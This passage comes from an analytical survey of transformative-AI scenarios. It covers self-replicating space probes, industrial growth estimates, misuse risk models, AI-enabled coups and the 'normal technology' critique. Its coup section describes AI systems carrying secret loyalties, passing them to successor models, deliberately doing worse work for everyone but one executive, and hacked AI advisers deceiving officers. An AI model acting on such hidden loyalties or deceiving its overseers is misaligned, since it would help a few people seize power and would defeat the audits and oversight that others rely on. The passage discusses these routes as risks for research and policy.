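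*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that space would be even harder to leave alone. A civilisation stays at home only if every group able to leave chooses not to or is stopped. Some groups would leave to spread their values, and others to escape their rulers. The rulers might launch probes first to prevent this, and a civilisation with no interest in distant galaxies might still claim them for fear that a rival would. The argument is strong if a launch takes few resources. If it took the resources of a whole civilisation, a few enthusiasts could not do it alone.

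### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production might speed up. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them moment to moment and uses what it learns to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double ordinary workers' output by bringing it closer to that of the best workers, and that running ordinary firms as well as the top ones would triple output. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. They think these gains would together raise physical output about tenfold.

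This would be a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. A tenfold gain also looks optimistic, because the best firms often have better machines and locations as well as better managers, and twice as many workers would need more tools and materials.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories start to build more factories. A large collection of machines would make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole collection without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar measure growth at this stage by how long the number of robots and similar machines takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time under full automation in two ways.

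One way to estimate how fast industry could double starts from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all that value went into new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, cutting the time to a year or less. But manufacturers also depend on other industries' mines, power stations and railways. A self-sufficient system would have to reproduce those too, so it would probably double more slowly.

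The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did six times the work of a labourer on $40,000 a year would do so in about five months. However, the robots would also have to build new factories, and finishing them in weeks instead of one to two years would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human designers and managers whose pay is part of the cost of a robot. Their main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, while an appendix concludes with "a few years". The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

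Growth would then accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots followed this pattern and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that would take three months each, and so on. Twelve doublings, enough to multiply the number of robots by about 4,000, would take a little over five and a half years instead of twelve.

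Such curves cannot continue indefinitely. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 exist today. Extending the cost curves to 10^14 robots gives final doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. The last figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to rely on the method for extrapolating that far.

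For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of doubling times on biology instead. Smaller things tend to be quicker to build, so manufacturers would have a reason to keep shrinking their machines, eventually to the scale of atoms. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with Davidson and MacAskill, calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a good model of an industrial system. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. They conclude that industrial doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

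Fruit flies show that physics allows complex things to copy themselves that quickly, but not that industry can do it. A fruit fly eats food that other organisms have already made, and it produces only more flies. An industrial system would have to start with rock and sunlight, and it would also have to make turbines, computer chips and whatever its owners wanted.

All three stages would probably come later than the software loop and run more slowly. Physical work covers a wider range of tasks than AI research, and data on it is expensive to collect. A company can copy a trained AI almost at once, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. AI algorithms also double in efficiency in a year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take between one and four years.

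### How many doublings the Sun allows

Repeated doubling would soon raise energy use far above today's level. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and about 8,500 times as much sunlight, 1.7 × 10^17 watts, reaches Earth. Thirteen doublings would multiply energy use by 8,192, bringing it to roughly that level. Reaching the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts would take about 44 doublings from today's use. The table shows how long these increases would take at three constant growth rates.

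| Energy use equal to | Doublings from today | Growing 3% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 300 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,000 years | 44 years | 44 months |

The totals depend far more on the doubling time than on the size of the resource. If the usable energy were a thousand times smaller than in the table, growth would stop only ten doublings earlier. The arithmetic shows that energy would not stop an industrial explosion early on, but not that anything could keep doubling every year for decades.

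Long before the thirteenth doubling, solar collectors on Earth would compete for room with farms, forests and seas. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more modest target, a hundredfold increase in energy use, which would require the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans. Solar panels turn only about a fifth of that light into electricity, so they would have to cover several times that area. With today's designs, the solar plants would also need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect miners to turn to poorer ores and engineers to use less copper or find substitutes.

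There is far more room in space. Solar farms that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work would increase humanity's energy use more than a billionfold.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how one might capture most of the Sun's output with a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The swarm would be a very large number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Lightweight mirrors would focus sunlight on engines or solar cells. Because each collector orbits independently, the swarm needs no exceptionally strong materials.

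The material would come from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Overcoming the planet's gravity to take it apart would require 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but the project would at first capture very little of the Sun's energy.

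Dismantling Mercury would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them, that a tenth of that delivered energy goes into launching material off the planet, and that half the material is suitable for new collectors. They also assume that turning rock into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years. On these figures, each square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in five years for more than 600 others. Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

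Covering the whole sphere from a start of one square kilometre takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months for 31 years. The calculation accounts for energy and raw material, but it assumes that diggers, refineries and launchers multiply just as fast. A seven-month doubling time is a little faster than the one year that Davidson and Hadshar estimate for the first robot factories on Earth. If the machinery doubled only every two years, the project would take more than a century.

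### Probes that copy themselves

To go further, Armstrong and Sandberg propose von Neumann probes, spacecraft that land on an asteroid or planet and build more of themselves from what they find there. Each would carry a "replicator" to start the copying. An acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree, so they consider 30 grams a reasonable mass for a replicator that contains an AI and tiny manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed design published in 1980.

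Large electromagnetic launchers powered by the swarm would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only for braking. Even so, a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator would need a mass of about 35 tonnes to brake from half the speed of light with a fission rocket. Braking from 99 per cent of the speed of light with the same rocket would take fuel with more mass than Jupiter.

The table shows how long it would take to launch at least two probes towards every reachable galaxy using the swarm's entire output. The times are for a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's energy and launchers that waste half of what they receive.

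| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title refer only to the energy for the launch. The journeys would take millions or billions of years. With the heavier replicator, which is closer to a design engineers have worked out, the launches would take centuries or millennia.

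Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust are the most vulnerable part of the design. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a collision with a grain of about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. Their design therefore sends 40 of the fastest probes to each galaxy so that one can be expected to arrive. If large dust grains were ten times as common, travel beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours would be difficult.

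They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe so large and old. If expansion is this easy, civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by setting out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. We see no visitors, perhaps because such civilisations are extremely rare or are hiding. Some step in the plan could also be much harder than it looks, so the absence of visible visitors is modest evidence against the plan.

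The Sun's output, the mass of Mercury and the energy needed to lift material from it are well established. Living things show that small systems can copy themselves using sunlight and common elements. Solar panels and fission reactors exist, but nobody has built a fission rocket that comes near the efficiency in the table. Nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself without human help, refined metal on another planet or shown that a machine can keep working for a million years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that whatever happens in nature can eventually happen under human control and that people can automate any task. They expected self-copying machines and AI to become available over "the next few millennia". An intelligence explosion might bring that date much closer by speeding up design, but someone would still have to build and test the machines.

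## The case that small groups could cause mass harm or seize power

An industrial explosion would take years of building, but a few people with powerful AI might do great harm much sooner. People often combine two separate arguments for this under the word "misuse". The first is that outsiders, such as terrorists and lone killers, might use widely available AI to kill on a scale that only states have managed so far. The second is that insiders, such as company executives, generals and heads of government, might take over a country using AI that hardly anyone else has. Wider access to powerful AI increases the danger from outsiders but reduces the danger from insiders.

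### Ability and motive

Killing large numbers of people usually takes skill, money and helpers. Few people have all three, and those who do rarely want to use them this way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to start a deadly epidemic probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the training and discipline. The exceptions became famous partly because they were so unusual. They include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995.

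Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation. An AI that could coach anyone through expert work would give the loner an expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint. Software agents can also do planning and research that would otherwise take a team, so an attacker could need fewer helpers, any of whom might go to the police. Money and materials are harder to replace, because a supplier can still refuse to sell. Trials and incident records are evidence about how much today's models help attackers, but the argument is mainly about more capable models.

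Amodei thinks the best objection is that most people who could carry out a biological attack might never try. Disturbed people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. Such an attack could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists have often shown great patience, and that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would still bet against an attack happening immediately after it becomes widely possible. His reply establishes that the danger is real, but not whether an attack would come in five years or five hundred.

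### A rough calculation

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a simple model of how long civilisation would survive if E actors each had the means to end it. Each actor uses those means with the same small probability P in any year, independently of the others. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

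The same method works for smaller attacks. It helps to split P into the share of capable people who try in a given year and the chance that an attempt succeeds:

expected deaths per year = N × s × q × D

Here N is the number of capable people, s is the share of them who try each year, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the number of deaths per successful attack. The figures below are invented, with D set at one million.

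| Case | Capable people (N) | Share who try each year (s) | Chance of success (q) | Median wait for a successful attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only experts are capable | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 690 years | 1,000 |
| AI makes many more people capable | 1 million | 1 in a million | 10% | 7 years | 100,000 |
| The new attackers are clumsier | 1 million | 1 in a million | 1% | 69 years | 10,000 |
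| Nine in ten are also deterred | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 690 years | 1,000 |

Because the terms are multiplied, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold, and nobody knows the share of people with intent to within a factor of ten. The table also keeps this share the same when AI makes more people capable. If Amodei is right about the correlation between ability and intent, the newly capable people would be more willing to cause harm than the experts, and the second case would be worse than the table shows.

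Sotos used scientific publications to estimate how many people could exploit some future technique for ending civilisation. About 180,000 people had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and he assumed that all of them could. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). With 2,755 capable people, it would be 251 years.

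Publishing papers is a poor measure of the ability to end civilisation. If all 180,000 authors had had that ability since 2015, the chance of surviving the eleven years since would have been about 14 per cent. Our survival is therefore some evidence that far fewer people had the ability, or that they were much less willing to use it. It is little evidence about a future in which AI has given more people that ability. Better defences would help, and Sotos treats them as reducing the number of people capable of a devastating attack.

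### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could not have kept the secret or removed all the glass and metal, and he thinks extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

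The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have very varied motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

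He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- In Type 1, mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- In Type 2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation. Two nuclear states would be in this position if whichever struck first would escape retaliation.
- In Type 2b, a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the total is devastating. A much more severe version of global warming would be an example.
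- In Type 0, a technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident.

The argument about outsiders concerns Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability, which depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

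Bostrom considers four remedies. He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and extremely costly, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much, guessing that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving the share who try would halve the expected deaths in the formula above, because that formula counts the same harm for every attack. Bostrom's estimate instead concerns the chance that enough attacks happen to devastate civilisation. That might take one attacker or thousands, so halving their number matters only if the threshold lies between the old number and the new one.

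The remaining remedies are much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI looks for suspicious activity and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would prevent wars between states and stop any state from refusing to monitor its own citizens. States might have to build these systems in advance, because a dangerous discovery could be used within days.

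### What the cure could do

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. He does not judge overall whether the protection would be worth the risk.

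Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive and had yet to see a data series that showed it. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. This is good evidence against the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball would be a sudden break from the trend.

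Surveillance might also increase the number of people who want mass destruction. Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of these people, known as the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about terrorists. The number of would-be attackers also wouldn't matter if surveillance stopped every attack, but a system that missed some could create more attackers than it caught.

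Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Funders could then avoid the worst lines of research without watching everyone. However, a good map would also help terrorists, so someone would have to decide who could see it.

### Taking power without supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for human supporters. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. These systems could be dangerous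 even under human control, because a would-be dictator would benefit from AI that reliably did what its developers wanted.

The paper identifies three risk factors, the most overt of which is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. For example, a company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would reduce productivity. These AIs might then obey an instruction that is legal but would later help someone seize power. Or an army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Good rules are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis courts and presidents may disagree about what is legal. A war might leave little time to test the rules.

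AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their institution while serving someone else. A chief executive whose staff had been replaced by obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems that an army buys. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. Better AI would help both auditors and conspirators, but auditors would be at a disadvantage if their own AI were weaker than the company's, or if the company restricted their access to its models and training data.

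The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one project. Inside a company, security rules might stop employees from using the systems' dangerous abilities but exempt the chief executive. Employees now need access to do research, and they would also lose it if AI took over that work.

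An intelligence explosion would make this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. If two companies' monthly growth rates rise by 10 percentage points every month, and one company is a month behind the other, the leader is 1.3 times as capable as its rival after three months and 2.2 times as capable after twelve. Under steady growth of 10 per cent a month, the ratio would stay at 1.1.

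These risk factors strengthen one another. An executive with exclusive access to advanced AI could make AI systems loyal to him without anyone else being able to detect it. Those systems could then deliberately do worse work for everyone else, which would widen his advantage.

### Routes to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI, as well as more familiar kinds of coup.

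| Route | How it would work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI obeys a leader's illegal orders | Autonomous forces that put one person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI obeys someone outside the chain of command | Autonomous forces built with compromised AI |
| Hacking | The plotters disable some military systems and seize others | Autonomous forces and a large lead in hacking |
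| Secret build-up | AI designs and makes weapons with hardly any human workers | Automated weapons research and factories |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | AI provides strategy, propaganda and surveillance | Exclusive access to strong AI, or loyal AI in government |

These routes would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Hacking enough weapons at once sounds difficult, but it would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software. The secret build-up looks the hardest, because it requires much of the industrial automation that the second and third stages of an industrial explosion would bring, and factories are difficult to hide. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which partly avoids this problem, a company openly builds factories for general-purpose robots, then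 switches them to making small armed drones when the government tries to break it up.

The familiar kinds of coup need the least new technology. A head of state could use AI to look for legal loopholes, monitor opponents and enforce laws selectively, tasks that now require many officials who might refuse or leak. Military plotters could hack an AI adviser that most officers use and make it tell those officers that the coup has already succeeded. Governments that raised most of their money from AI companies rather than from citizens might also become less accountable, as has happened in many countries rich in oil or minerals.

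Each route needs several things to go wrong, and the paper's scenarios show that this is possible, not how likely it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself show that catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought's answer is that AI could replace the people who now provide that correction, including soldiers who refuse orders and employees who report wrongdoing. This is persuasive for a heavily automated state, but much less so for one that uses AI mainly as an adviser and still needs people to make arrests.

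Amodei is probably more worried about seizures of power than about attacks by individuals. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but also lists democratic governments and AI companies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

### Who should have access

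Restricting powerful AI reduces the number of outsiders who can misuse it, but gives the remaining users a larger advantage over everyone else. Publishing it narrows that advantage but lets more people misuse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who worry about both new weapons and human takeover, want many parties within and across countries to keep access to frontier AI. Bostrom's remedies, like restricted access, would give some people more power over everyone else. In his Panopticon surveillance system, human officers decide how to respond to suspicious behaviour. If loyal AI replaced those officers, whoever controlled it would have most of what a dictator needs.

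A dangerous system could be shared with more than one user without being available to everyone. Suppose a thousand auditors, legislators and officials had access, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting an attack, as in the table. They would make about one attempt every thousand years, whereas a million users would make about one a year. The thousand could still watch the company's leaders and one another. This calculation leaves out theft, which could quickly turn limited access into wide access. Letting the auditors use the system on monitored servers would therefore be safer than giving them copies.

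Forethought recommends this middle course for the most dangerous abilities and wider access for others. It would share strategic advice with the public where possible, because such advice does little to help terrorists but could give a single politician a large advantage. People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first. Several government bodies would oversee military research but would not share its results widely. Employees and outside auditors would have access to the AI that does AI research, so they could check it for secret loyalties.

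Other measures work against both outsiders and insiders. Companies can train models to refuse help with mass killing and coups, keep records of how people use them, and protect the models from thieves and the companies' own executives. A government could also merge the leading AI companies into a single project, which could improve security and reduce the pressure to race but would leave the state dependent on one supplier that nobody else was equipped to check. Forethought advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. That seems right if several companies can protect their systems well, but the case against centralisation is weaker if a thief only needs to break into the least secure company.

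## The case for slow, uneven change

The scenarios so far require AI to take over whole kinds of work in laboratories, factories or armies within a few years. Their best-known critics doubt this. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

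### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product. In diffusion, the product spreads through society, which may require new laws and differently organised firms. Each stage has its own limits on its pace, so faster invention does little to speed up the others.

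Turning a method into a product is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced data for better software. This process took over twenty years, because safety limited how much driving each new version could do. Test results can also be misleading. A sepsis-detection tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected doctors' own diagnoses.

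AI adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

They expect the last stage to be the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they moved power to where they needed it, rearranged the factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took about 40 years. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the equivalent stage for AI had not really started, even in software engineering.

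The comparison with electricity has limits. An electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas a capable AI could plan a reorganisation, write the software for it and train the staff. New firms could also build around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Neither shortcut would help a hospital much if it has to satisfy regulators, so the speed of change would probably vary a great deal between industries.

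### Weak links

Economists have a separate argument for slow change. Suppose a programmer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four talking to customers and testing. If AI makes the coding instantaneous and nothing else changes, a day's work takes four hours, so the programmer can do twice as much. However good AI becomes at coding, it cannot raise output further. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, output is multiplied by

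1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula assumes that the tasks are complements, so extra code cannot make up for too little testing, and the tasks that AI leaves unchanged are the weak links. The same formula gives a rough estimate for a whole economy if f is a product's share of output. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

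In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to research. They found that automating research could make growth accelerate indefinitely, but that stages which still needed people might cap it (Sytsma, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, 2025). Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the standard model of the software loop, observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. The American economy has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will raise that rate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

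Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the argument with a model of the American economy. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. Even so, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results from the paper in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

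Such forecasts depend heavily on how soon AI can do each task. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double output in under six years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts at least 30 per cent by then, because its author expects automation to come earlier.

Weak links therefore delay large gains but don't rule them out. In the table, raising AI's share of the work from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit tenfold, as much as going from nothing to 90 per cent. Sytsma's simulations for the research organisation RAND show a similar threshold. They compare an economy where AI agents can replace workers with one where AI only assists them. When agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, annual growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher in the economy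 with agents. Smaller shares brought much smaller gains. The simulations illustrate the threshold but don't test it, because the model assumes that human population growth holds back the economy with assistive AI.

Weak links offer less reassurance about misuse. Jones points out that damage to a single link can be very harmful, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

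### Doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They argue that one cannot rank different species on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

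In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to a strong program, because fast calculation decides the game. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. In many tasks, chance limits performance, and they believe skilled people are already close to that limit. Narayanan gives the example of forecasting the weather a year ahead, which no intelligence could do precisely, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

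These arguments don't show that superintelligence is impossible. They assume that AI will outperform people in few fields by as much as it does in chess, and that assumption looks weakest where speed matters. If an AI did a month of research overnight, its supervisors would have to approve work they had not understood or delay it while they studied it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that requiring a person to approve every decision tends to lead to rubber-stamping or to losing out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which could work well as long as AI cannot outwit the people who rely on them. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so their optimism about control has little bearing on coups carried out with autonomous weapons.

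### Fields where answers are easy to check

AI progresses unevenly partly because of how developers train it. When a computer can check the answers, a model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and training can reinforce whatever worked. A computer can run code against tests and check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Nobody can grade a legal strategy or a business plan this way, because the result may take years to appear and depends on what other people do.

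In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan argued that AI is still much better at tasks with checkable answers than at others. He thinks self-improving AI could soon make large gains in speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, but that creativity will be harder to improve because nobody knows how to test it well.

He allowed that AI might already have shown creativity in a few narrow areas, such as the Erdős problems, a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Checkable and creative work overlap in these cases, since finding a proof can take imagination even when checking it is mechanical. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe could also extend beyond algorithms to coding and many parts of mathematics, and might eventually spread to other fields.

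Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the spillover might be slow because AI gets good at what it can practise, and for most jobs the written record describes the work but does not contain it. Training on it is like trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing any games. A more efficient learning algorithm would not help if the data did not exist, and simulations would not supply it, because nobody knows how customers or voters will react until they do. Reed concludes that broad ability will come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive, and that automated research in an isolated data centre would mostly produce AI that is good at its own tests. As evidence that tests mislead, he cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

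One objection is that automated researchers might invent an AI that learns a new job as quickly as a talented recruit. Reed answers that the researchers would need a variety of real problems to compare learning methods. He may be right about a data centre cut off from the outside world, but hundreds of millions of people already bring real problems to AI companies. The shortage of data is therefore probably less severe for office work than for work such as surgery or diplomacy.

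### The figures for 2026

Software engineering is the best test of these ideas so far, because coding tools are good, engineers have adopted them quickly and few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor review the evidence in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by arguing that AI has sped up writing software, but not deciding what to build or delivering something the team can answer for.

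Narayanan estimates that writing code, the middle part, was originally about a third of the work. The weak-links formula then predicts that writing code eight times as fast would raise output by 41 per cent, not far from the 30 per cent in the study. The match is only rough, because agents may write longer code than people do and each release may now contain more.

Poor reliability may partly explain why people still have to check so much. An agent that is 70 per cent accurate might succeed every time on the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company could hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, so someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

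The employment figures also show little upheaval. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 2 per cent had made large staff cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21 per cent had made them in anticipation of AI.

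The New York figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies fill in the form themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, which layoff notices do not record. A Federal Reserve study they cite finds that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study does not count the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own businesses.

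These figures provide little evidence for slow change over an intelligence explosion. People who expect an explosion think it will begin when AI can do nearly all AI research, so their view allows for offices changing little before then. The figures are stronger evidence against predictions that good coding tools would quickly put most programmers out of work.

### Whether the bottlenecks will last

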